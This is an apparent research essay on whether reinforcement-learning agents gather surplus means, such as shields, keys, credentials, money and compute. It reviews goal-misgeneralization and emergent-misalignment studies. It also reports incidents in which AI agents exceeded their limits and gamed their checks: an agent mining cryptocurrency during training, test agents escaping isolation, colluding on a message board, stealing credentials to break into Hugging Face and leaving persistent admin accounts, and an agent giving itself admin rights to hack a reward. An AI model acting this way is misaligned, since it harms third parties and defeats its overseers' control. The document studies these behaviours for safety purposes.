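Shah and colleagues built a similar test in which the agent's success made further preparation useless. In their game, Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it, unless it holds a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in one turn, so it cannot always outrun them. Five shields are enough to destroy all the monsters, but the agent can hold up to ten.

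The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten agents for each length. They dropped the best and the worst of each ten and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps each. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes has good reason to collect shields for nearly all of its training. After that, the trained agents have often destroyed every monster, and shields are then useless.

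The agents trained on 25 steps still sought out shields, and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The agents trained on 25 steps did not ignore apples altogether, so Shah and colleagues place them between the intended behaviour and a policy of always preferring shields.

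Too little practice with apples could explain some of the missing apples, but not the extra shields. Each agent trained for at least three billion steps, so the agents did not lack training overall. As with the keys, the training episodes contained few situations that would have taught the agent when to stop collecting shields. As Shah and colleagues point out, the agents did have some relevant evidence, because apples brought a reward and shields never did, but it was not enough.

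This result suggests that short episodes may not reliably keep preparation modest. Longer episodes can lead training to reward gathering more of a means, but shorter ones may end before the agent reaches the point where it should stop gathering. If every call ended as soon as the maintenance robot had loaded its tray and fixed the first leak, the robot would learn little about whether to load more wrenches after fixing the last leak in the building.

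The agents may also have kept extra shields because they were uncertain. An agent that has rarely seen the grid without monsters has little evidence about whether they will come back, so it could be sensible to hold a few shields in reserve. Under the epistemic POMDP, this would count as hedging, though an observer who knows the danger has passed would call the shields surplus. Nothing in the experiment indicates that the agents reasoned this way, but the number of shields doesn't show whether they collected them out of habit or as a precaution. A better test would be to give the agents clear evidence that no more monsters would come and see whether they stopped collecting shields.

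Agents that keep learning after the situation changes may correct themselves, but the correction can come too late if they have used up what they need to recover. In another game, Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously while it chopped trees for reward. New trees appear more quickly when more are standing, so the best policy is to spare trees when they are scarce. Once the agent became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, after which the chance of a new one was only one in a million at each step. It earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the trees never came back. This is not a case of excessive preparation, because the trees were the source of the reward.

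### Questions with known answers

Information can also be unnecessary. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher learned the pattern only from these examples and a short description in its input, without reinforcement learning on the task.

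The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, adjusting the number of questions to match, but it always asked at least one. For 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was and gave the answer only after the user told it. The question was unnecessary because the description said that the computer provides the value of an expression once it knows all the variables.

This resembles collecting surplus keys, but it is weaker evidence about preparation. The model faced no penalty for asking a question and had no reward to gain or lose. In all ten examples, the computer asked a question before answering, so a language model predicting how the text was likely to continue could repeat that pattern without any tendency to seek information. The experiment does show that a model can keep taking a learned preparatory step when the need for it falls to zero, even though this model handled other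 changes in the need correctly.

### More of the same means

In all three cases of surplus, the agent gathered something that had been useful in training, so these are examples of transfer in quantity. Keys and shields were familiar objects that worked as they had before. Neither game offered a new kind of means, such as a tool that could open chests without a key, so the results don't show whether agents would use an unfamiliar means or ignore it.

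They do not show transfer in scope either, because the assigned task was still under way in each case. The agent with too many keys still had a chest to open, the agent with too many shields still had apples to collect, and Gopher had not yet given an answer when it asked its unnecessary question. This was true even in Monster Gridworld, where the agents kept gathering shields after they no longer needed them and well beyond the length of their training episodes. A test for transfer in scope would have to let the agent keep acting after it finished the task.

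The games also limited what a surplus could do. A key could open any chest but had no other use, and holding several did not make it easier to get more. The number of shields was capped. Money and computing power, by contrast, serve many purposes, and an agent can often use them to obtain more. Developers would notice an agent that wastes time on spare keys because its score would be lower, but an agent that acquires spare money might do its assigned task just as well as before.

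It is also unclear how common such behaviour is. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples show little about how often it occurs in practice. They reproduced the coin result with a different training algorithm, but did not repeat the keys-and-chests experiment. Their comparison suggests that the surplus of shields depended heavily on the length of the training episodes, since it disappeared when episodes were long enough to include time without monsters.

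## What language models bring to agent training

The agents in the games of keys and shields began training with no knowledge of the world, so whatever they knew about keys came from the game. An agent built on a language model has already learned a great deal before its first training task.

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its models, gives a figure of 45 trillion tokens, from material that also includes images and records of computer use. Reinforcement learning comes later, and the incentive claim covers only that stage, because J is an average over the reinforcement learning tasks.

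Pretraining text describes what money, computing power and passwords are for. It also describes people seeking them, for example by saving for emergencies or asking for administrator access they may need later. A maintenance robot that has only loaded tools might overlook a credit card, but a language model controlling the robot would already have learned what the card can buy. Taking the card would be transfer in kind relative to the robot's training tasks, but the model would not have to discover anything new. The same text describes people keeping to budgets, returning what they borrow and going to prison for theft. Pretraining therefore probably supplies many dispositions towards money, and later training can favour some over others.

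### How training can strengthen an existing disposition

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this process. They treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where w_i is the probability that it acts on policy i. Reinforcement learning changes only these weights. Each weight is proportional to exp(η_i), where η_i is an adjustable number. If r_i is the average training reward of policy i and r_avg is the average reward of the whole mixture, then training by gradient ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises reward fastest, gives

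rate of change of η_i = w_i · (r_i − r_avg)

The weight of any policy that earns less reward than the best one eventually shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for best, the largest initial weight keeps growing relative to the others, because w_i also appears on the right-hand side of the equation. The more often the model already follows a policy, the more practice and therefore reinforcement that policy gets.

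Suppose a software agent's training tasks each require one access key. Before reinforcement learning, the model gives up 50% of the time, collects every key it can find 30% of the time, and requests only the key it needs 20% of the time. Giving up earns 0 and the other two policies each earn 1, so surplus keys bring no extra reward. According to the equation, by the time giving up has fallen to 1%, the model collects every key about 82% of the time and requests only the one it needs about 17% of the time. If the starting rates of those two policies were swapped, their final rates would be swapped too.

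The comparison of the four maintenance robots did not show which of several tied policies training would produce. In this model, the result depends on which policy was most common at the start, and pretraining largely determines that for a language model. A small penalty may not change the outcome. If collecting surplus keys reduced the reward from 1 to 0.99, that policy would eventually disappear, but it would become more common at first, and a training run that ended early could leave it in the majority.

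This model leaves out that real training also changes the policies. In partial support of the model, Barzdukas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning may mainly make a language model use its existing reasoning abilities more often instead of developing new ones. Extending this to a disposition to acquire money or access is an inference, and it requires knowing how common such dispositions are after pretraining, which neither study measured.

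### How broad agent training has become

If reinforcement learning tasks never called for money or credentials, training would have no reason to strengthen a disposition to seek them. DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives the number of agent tasks of each kind:

| What the agent does | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | 50,275 | Real tools |
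| Fixes software | 24,667 | Real tools |
| Solves problems by running code | 5,908 | Real tools |
| Other tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic |

DeepSeek had another AI agent write the 1,827 environments in the last group. Search and software repair make up 88% of the 85,267 tasks, so the tasks are less varied than their number suggests. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on this model's reinforcement learning as on its pretraining.

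In one of the synthetic tasks, the agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou within a budget. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total and the attraction ticket less than 120. The agent can look up hotels, restaurants and transport and submit a plan, but it has no tool for earning or moving money, so the task rewards keeping within a spending limit and gives the agent no reason to accumulate funds. The agent also knows every requirement at the start, so it doesn't need to prepare for unexpected ones.

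By September 2026, DeepSeek was building imitations of commercial online software, company applications and specialised business systems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how these imitations copy the real systems' data formats and restrictions, and how the company turns failures its employees report into new training environments. Coding tasks come from public software projects and from the work of employees and partners. Some AI agents write the tasks, others attempt them, and another checks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek attributes essentially all its gains from this stage of training to the scale, variety and checkability of the data and environments, since the training algorithm was standard.

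The description omits the number of environments and whether they include budgets, rented machines, user accounts or missing permissions. Imitations of business systems probably include accounts with limited permissions, and perhaps payments, but that is a guess. DeepSeek's description of the 1,827 earlier environments does not break them down by resource either. So a developer may publish a lot about its training without revealing which means of completing tasks it rewarded. Training practices may also differ at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

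The figures for computing are much larger. Agents usually work in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where they can run commands and change files without affecting anything outside. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), one job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, each close enough to a real machine to run ordinary browsers and software installers. Training V4.1-Flash took millions at once. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, reports 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents over two weeks, or about 25,000 per run. These numbers measure volume rather than variety, because thousands of sandboxes can hold separate attempts at the same task. They also do not show that agents learn to acquire computing power, since the training program supplies the machine. But an agent that trains in such a sandbox practises with the same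 software it would use to rent a server or find a password. DeepSeek says that one of its main difficulties at this scale is containing the misbehaviour of increasingly capable agents.

Training can also reward an agent for finding a way round an obstacle. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a method that gives an agent extra support during training and removes it afterwards. When the usual software tests were blocked, the agent wrote its own checks in 48.5% of cases, compared with 13.3% for an agent trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In simulated apps, it more often read how an app's interface worked before first using it, which is harmless preparation. It also completed an account recovery that the GRPO-trained agent failed to complete, using behaviour that had succeeded on a training task. Regaining access to an account is a way of obtaining a credential, so an agent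 trained this way would not need transfer in kind to seek credentials elsewhere. However, completing one account recovery is far from having a general policy of collecting credentials.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes reliable transfer to unfamiliar settings as the core of advanced agent ability. To make tasks more varied, its task generator becomes less likely to choose a tool each time it uses that tool. If the behaviour claim held for these agents, this part of their training would have failed.

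### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

DeepSeek reports that V3.2 did well on several tests whose environments and tools were not used in its reinforcement learning. The scores measure only the finished model, so they don't show how much it learned in reinforcement learning and how much it already knew. DeepSeek also observed that the model often checked its work redundantly, sometimes until it exceeded its limit of 128,000 tokens. Like Gopher's unnecessary question, these checks produced information the model didn't need, but here the extra information lowered its performance.

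Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning separately. They used GRPO to train copies of the language model Qwen2.5, in its 3-billion and 7-billion parameter versions, each copy in one of five environments. These were WebShop, a shopping site; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; AlfWorld, where it does household chores; and BabyAI, where it moves around a simulated grid. The researchers then tested each copy in all five environments and averaged its scores over eight attempts per task.

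They first tested transfer within an environment by dividing its tasks into easy and hard ones. Training the larger model on only the easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training also reduced the number of turns agents needed. In BabyAI, the smaller model averaged 10.76 turns per task before training and 4.19 after training on the easy tasks.

Transfer between environments was much weaker. These are the larger model's scores out of 100:

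| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| AlfWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

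On average, the larger model gained about 41 points in its training environment and 3.44 in the others, compared with about 51 and 3.32 for the smaller model. The first row shows how much the model could do before this training, including a score of 67 in BabyAI.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, apparently because it learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training on BabyAI cut the same score by nearly two thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list, which other environments do not provide.

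The small average gains are limited evidence for the behaviour claim because they measure success, and a habit can carry over without improving success. The BabyAI agent did worse at shopping partly because it carried over a habit. An agent that learned to gather twice the materials it needed could do so in every environment, and its scores would change only if the surplus made it fail. The agents were also much smaller than leading commercial models, which may transfer more.

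Xi and colleagues used another language model to classify the agents' errors. In every environment, more than 10% of the errors involved what the researchers call confirmation bias, where an agent was overconfident and did not check further. Trained language-model agents can therefore gather too much information, but they can also gather too little, as the robot zookeeper did when it trusted its map.

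Agents usually kept what they had learned in one environment when the researchers trained them in a second. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.88 it reached after training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. A developer who looked only at the latest stage of training could therefore underestimate the range of demands the agent had learned to prepare for. Harmful habits also persisted, and adding BabyAI after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.30 to 23.0.

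### When the change stays in training

In Xi's experiment, training in one environment usually left an agent's performance in other environments about the same or slightly better. Barzdukas and colleagues, however, built language models whose performance collapses outside the setting they were trained in. An earlier version of their work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, calls this generalization resistance.

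In one experiment, researchers taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters responding to multiple-choice questions. Each question carried a label, A or B, but the questions under the two labels were identical. "Alice" answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After learning from 1,500 example answers, the model responded as each character about half the time.

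The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now almost always answered as Alice, who refuses B questions. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not forgotten how to answer them. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model answered as Bob and refused the A questions.

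The same pattern appeared in three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the researchers replaced the two labels with two different sets of questions, so it does not require artificial labels. In a larger version with six labels and 20 characters, each character answered questions under three of the labels. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered questions under all three, and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero.

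Another version used years as labels. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. The researchers trained the model on questions from 2025 and then on questions from 2026, as a developer might keep updating an agent with recent tasks. Each round improved accuracy on that year's questions, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero.

An agent could learn restraint this way too. If a developer notices an agent collecting unnecessary keys, they might add training tasks that penalize this behavior. But if the model already contains a policy that avoids unnecessary keys on training tasks and collects them elsewhere, the new tasks may select that policy, and the penalty would have no effect in deployment. A tendency to collect keys might also appear only in training. Neither outcome requires the agent to plan to deceive anyone, because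 the selection depends only on reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the conditional policies into their models, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how often they arise naturally. They acknowledge that the tests are small and artificial. For these failures to arise naturally, a language model would need to recognise training tasks, and they cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish synthetic tests from real use.

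### When narrow training spreads

Other experiments found the opposite. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The same group's follow-up, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), argues that making a model broadly misaligned is easier than confining the bad behaviour to one task. This fits Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to represent. For example, "give harmful advice" has one fewer condition than "give harmful advice about medicine only".

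These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Their experiment is closer to agent training than training a model to imitate bad advice is, because reward reinforced the behaviour that generalized. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also concludes that recent evidence suggests that reward hacking generalizes widely.

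How far the behaviour spreads seems to depend on how closely a new situation resembles the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or one of Turner and Soligo's three kinds of bad advice. They tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal representation was from its average for the training prompts. Another language model rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100.

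Answers were less harmful the further a prompt was from the training data. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. For the original models it was only −0.07. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer of each network with the strongest correlation. The automatic ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

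The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The code versions were less effective at producing misaligned answers, by 52.5% on average. The researchers also tested whether all models trained on such data acquire the same general tendency to be harmful. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Suppressing the direction in its internal activity that the researchers associated with misalignment reduced this rate to 1.30%. When they instead suppressed the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate rose to 15.28%, which is hard to explain if both models had learned the same thing.

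*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reproduced misalignment from narrow training but found it much more brittle than earlier work had suggested. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

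These findings are compatible with generalization resistance. Barzdukas and colleagues gave their models policies that already treated two kinds of question differently, and training selected between those policies. If a model has no existing policy of giving bad advice only about medicine, training may have no narrow policy to select. To predict whether a habit of acquisition will spread, a developer would therefore need to know which policies the model already has, as well as which tasks are in training.

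None of these studies trained a model to hedge. The models answered questions, learned from bad examples or exploited a scoring system, and Xi's agents knew their goal from the start. The results don't show that hedging spreads as easily as harmful advice.

Li's measure of distance could still help test this. The regression experiments had no way to measure how different a credit card is from a wrench, but a language model represents requests for both internally. Researchers could train a model to carry spare tools, then check whether it also gathers spare credentials, and whether it does so more often in situations that the original model represents as similar to those it was trained on. The measure has limits even for harmful advice. It failed to predict how answers changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added a few random tokens to the end, and they tested it only on models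 that learned by imitation.

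## Recorded cases of agents acquiring money, compute and credentials

Language-model agents have already taken computing power and credentials that nobody told them to take. Such cases are not automatically evidence about preparation, because an agent may have needed a password for the job in hand or misunderstood its instructions. To show hedging that has outgrown its training, a case should pass four tests:

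- Unrequested: neither the task nor the instructions ask for the means.
- Unneeded: no current demand calls for the means, as far as the agent can tell.
- Kept: the agent holds or stores the means for later use.
- Costly: getting the means takes time, reward or safety away from the agent's own task.

A maintenance robot that fetches a credit card to buy a fuse for the current call does not pass all four tests, because it needs the card. A robot that has already replaced the fuse, spends ten minutes fetching the card and then keeps it on its tray passes all four. Need depends on what the agent believes, because an agent can prepare for a demand that does not exist. The agent must also give something up to get the surplus, because training gives it no reason to refuse a surplus that requires no sacrifice, so taking one shows little. An agent that fails these tests can still do serious harm.

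### Money as part of the job

Making money is part of the assignment in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and in Project Vend, where Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop. So these tasks would reveal something about hedging only if the agent gathered money its instructions gave it no reason to gather. For example, a researcher could set a fixed profit target and see whether the agent keeps earning after reaching it.

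### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a language-model agent that writes software and carries out other computer tasks. ROME's assignment had nothing to do with money. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach internal systems, as well as network traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of calculation.

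The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining and, in another instance, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

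The mining therefore passes the tests of being unrequested and unneeded, at least by the team's account. Cryptocurrency is useful as preparation only if the agent can spend it later, and it is unknown whether the agent kept anything. The team does not report the agent's reasoning, whether the mining produced any money, where the money would have gone or whether the agent could have reached it later.

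It is also unclear whether mining lowered the agent's score. Mining took computing capacity away from training and raised the company's bills, but this burden fell on the developers. If the agent could mine alongside its assigned task without lowering its score, training neither rewarded nor discouraged the mining.

*Let It Flow* discloses more about its training data than most reports do. The team built 76,000 task instances and records of agents attempting them, covering software repair, system administration and data science, among other subjects. The data also included a simulated online shop, where the agent searched for products and placed orders, and a simulated billing system. The agent therefore practised spending money and managing accounts, but the report describes no task that rewarded earning money. If that description is complete, the agent's cryptocurrency mining was transfer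 to a kind of task that its reinforcement learning did not include, although the model could have known about mining from pretraining.

The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase suggests that mining served some further purpose, but the published evidence doesn't show one, and it doesn't quite rule out an accident. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the suspicious traffic. It could have set up a mining program deliberately, or it could have run downloaded software with a mining program hidden inside.

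### Break-ins at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a secret piece of data called the flag, and was supposed to work alone without internet access. Instead, agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

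METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

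According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on July 10 and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. They also ran programs on a cloud computer that someone else was renting and stored files in another person's online account.

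Nobody at OpenAI had asked for any of this. Whether the agents needed it depends on their goal, and accounts of that goal differ. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI also describes an attempt to find solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

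The agents had already found a way to produce correct flags without solving their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. The scorer made no such check, and by METR's account, the agents could have submitted the flags they had and received full marks. Many agents were also confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

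METR had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive each one expressed. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and the analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

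On either account of the motive, most of the acquisition fails the test of being unneeded, because the agents expected it to help with tasks they had not finished. They did not know how the scorer worked, so they hedged by gathering resources that would help if it worked in certain ways, though the demand they prepared for did not exist.

One agent applied something close to the test for a single item of preparation. It had planned to leave a program running when it submitted its answer, partly to try another way of getting a passing score. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the program would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its task in more than 20%, so it removed the program. An agent with a fixed habit of taking every precaution would have kept it. Written reasoning may not reflect what determines an agent's choice, but in this case the agent's action matched its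 reasoning.

The broader interest in infrastructure and credentials looks more like the rule of keeping options open. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Some reasoned that general capabilities would benefit the other agents. But the classification did not separate agents that wanted access for unknown future tasks from those that wanted it for current tasks, so the figure of 66 out of 100 does not measure how often agents were stockpiling.

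A few agents also declined to use what they had, though this was rare. One avoided the attack because it judged the activity malicious. Another held a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but it kept using other stolen credentials.

### Access that outlasted the agents

Training normally gives an agent no reason to stock up for later episodes. At OpenAI, however, anything an agent left in a shared system was available to others.

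In late June, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to the internal service that supplied them with software packages. One agent created a persistent user account there, and agents used the access until early July. OpenAI then shut down and replaced the service, but by July 13 agents had administrator credentials again. METR could not establish whether or how they used these credentials. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in the service. According to OpenAI, they used it to regain administrator access.

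This access lasted and later agents benefited from it, but that doesn't show that the earlier agents left it for them. The earlier agents may have stored it for their own use or for other agents working at the time. It could also have been useful immediately, because many agents were trying to swap the software they had to attack for an easier version, and administrator rights would have made that simpler.

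When OpenAI responded to the intrusion on July 20, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. One account gives the same rights as 22, so this looks like a habit from training of collecting more than is needed, as when an agent collects more keys than there are chests. However, several agents may each have made their own account. A spare account is also useful if someone closes the first one, as OpenAI had done two weeks earlier.

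Some agents made sacrifices to get information that could help only other agents. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer behaved. Several agents therefore set up automatic messages that would report on the scorer after they stopped, though this risked spoiling their own results. For such experiments, others recruited agents that had little budget left. One recruit still had a very large budget and hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to. It reasoned that its chance of success might already be close to zero, because it thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway.

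Of the recorded cases, this is the closest to transfer in scope, because the information arrived after the agent's own task was over. But it was information rather than money or access, and it was meant for agents still trying to pass the same test.

Such sacrifices could raise the average reward across episodes. When thousands of agents run the same policy and can help one another, a policy that gives up a little reward in one episode may earn more in hundreds of others. The formula for J leaves out this effect because it assumes that what happens in one episode does not affect another. Common training methods would not readily discover such a policy, because they credit an agent's actions with the reward from its own episode. OpenAI offers a simpler explanation. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit generalized to improvised channels,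 whose use training then reinforced in rare cases.

The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Case | Unrequested | Unneeded | Kept | Costly to the agent's own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a business task | No | No | As the task requires | No |
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | Yes | Yes, according to the team | Unknown | Unknown, but costly to the developers |
| Credentials and computing power in the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Mostly no | For use during the attack | Some time and effort |
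| Administrator access to OpenAI's package service | Yes | Unclear | Yes, and later agents reused it | Some time and effort |
| Information about the scorer for other agents | Yes | The agent did not need it, but others did | Yes, by the other agents | Yes, sometimes the whole task |

None of these cases clearly passes all four tests. ROME's mining is the best example of an agent acquiring something its task did not need, but there is no sign that ROME saved anything for later. The administrator access lasted, but it may have had an immediate purpose.

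### What training had rewarded

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to reward hacking, impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents, and cites a review of the models' training as support. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and received a positive reward.

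Other training tasks depended on files that the agents could not reach. In May, one agent used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. OpenAI had not meant to create impossible tasks, but at the scale of its training it could not ensure that every task worked as intended. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings for unauthorised tools and access more often as one training run went on.

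These examples fit the incentive claim, but they show a weakness in relying on it to keep preparation modest. A developer's description of a task may not list everything the task requires. For example, publishing a post doesn't normally require administrator rights unless the post must carry an impossible time. A broken tool or missing file can unintentionally bring a general-purpose means into the support of the training distribution. The agents that broke into Hugging Face may therefore have needed little transfer to a new kind of behavior, since training had already rewarded some of them for gaining unauthorized access.

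The pattern of participation also suggests that unfinished tasks drove the behaviour. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 total, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. If agents had wanted credentials for their own sake, their participation should have depended much less on whether the assigned task was solvable, although agents that finish early also have less time to collect anything.

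### Imitation and misunderstanding

Reward hacking explains ROME's mining less well, because mining would not raise an agent's score for repairing software. Imitation of pretraining text seems more plausible. A model that is running on a powerful server with few restrictions may act as an intruder in its pretraining text would. Reinforcement learning could then make the behaviour more common if it occurred in episodes that earned a high reward for other reasons. Reward hacking and imitation could also work together, since research on emergent misalignment suggests that reward hacking in one area can lead to bad behaviour in others.

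Imitation may have shaped the Hugging Face attack too. Human attackers also collect credentials and use each one to reach the next system, and the agents were working on a hacking test. But imitation alone would not explain why agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board.

Misread instructions are an unlikely explanation for most of the attack. The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and in the records it checked, METR found no agent that thought the attack was part of the test. Misunderstanding became a somewhat more plausible explanation once agents began giving one another work. Of the 100 agents in the motive analysis, 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. For ROME, the only evidence is the team's statement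 that no prompt included a request for mining.

### How often it happens

The Hugging Face figures do not show how often agents in general acquire resources without being asked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. The agents read the same messages and recruited one another, so their decisions were not independent, and one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did.

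After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The comparison was controlled but preliminary, and a ratio does not give the rate in either setting. The test also measures only break-ins by agents with an unfinished task, not how often agents gather access that no task needs. Still, the size of the drop shows that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. A rate measured in a research environment may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a commercial product, and a model with a low rate in the product may still have the disposition to break in.

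### What the records cannot settle

Neither investigation could fully trace the behaviour to its source. METR's work did not cover how training had produced it. OpenAI examined its own training records and published examples and trends, but not the full set of tasks or how often training rewarded each kind of method. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how far an agent that seeks credentials has gone beyond its training.

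Even a complete list of an agent's training tasks would leave its reason for acquiring something uncertain. Researchers could test the reason more directly by varying what the agent expects to happen next. After an agent finishes a task, they could offer it a credential in exchange for some of its remaining reward. They would tell some agents that more, unspecified tasks will follow and tell others that there will be none. An agent that acquires credentials to prepare for unknown tasks should accept more often when it expects more work. One that has learned to collect credentials for their own sake should accept about equally often in both cases, while one that sought access only to finish its assigned task should decline.

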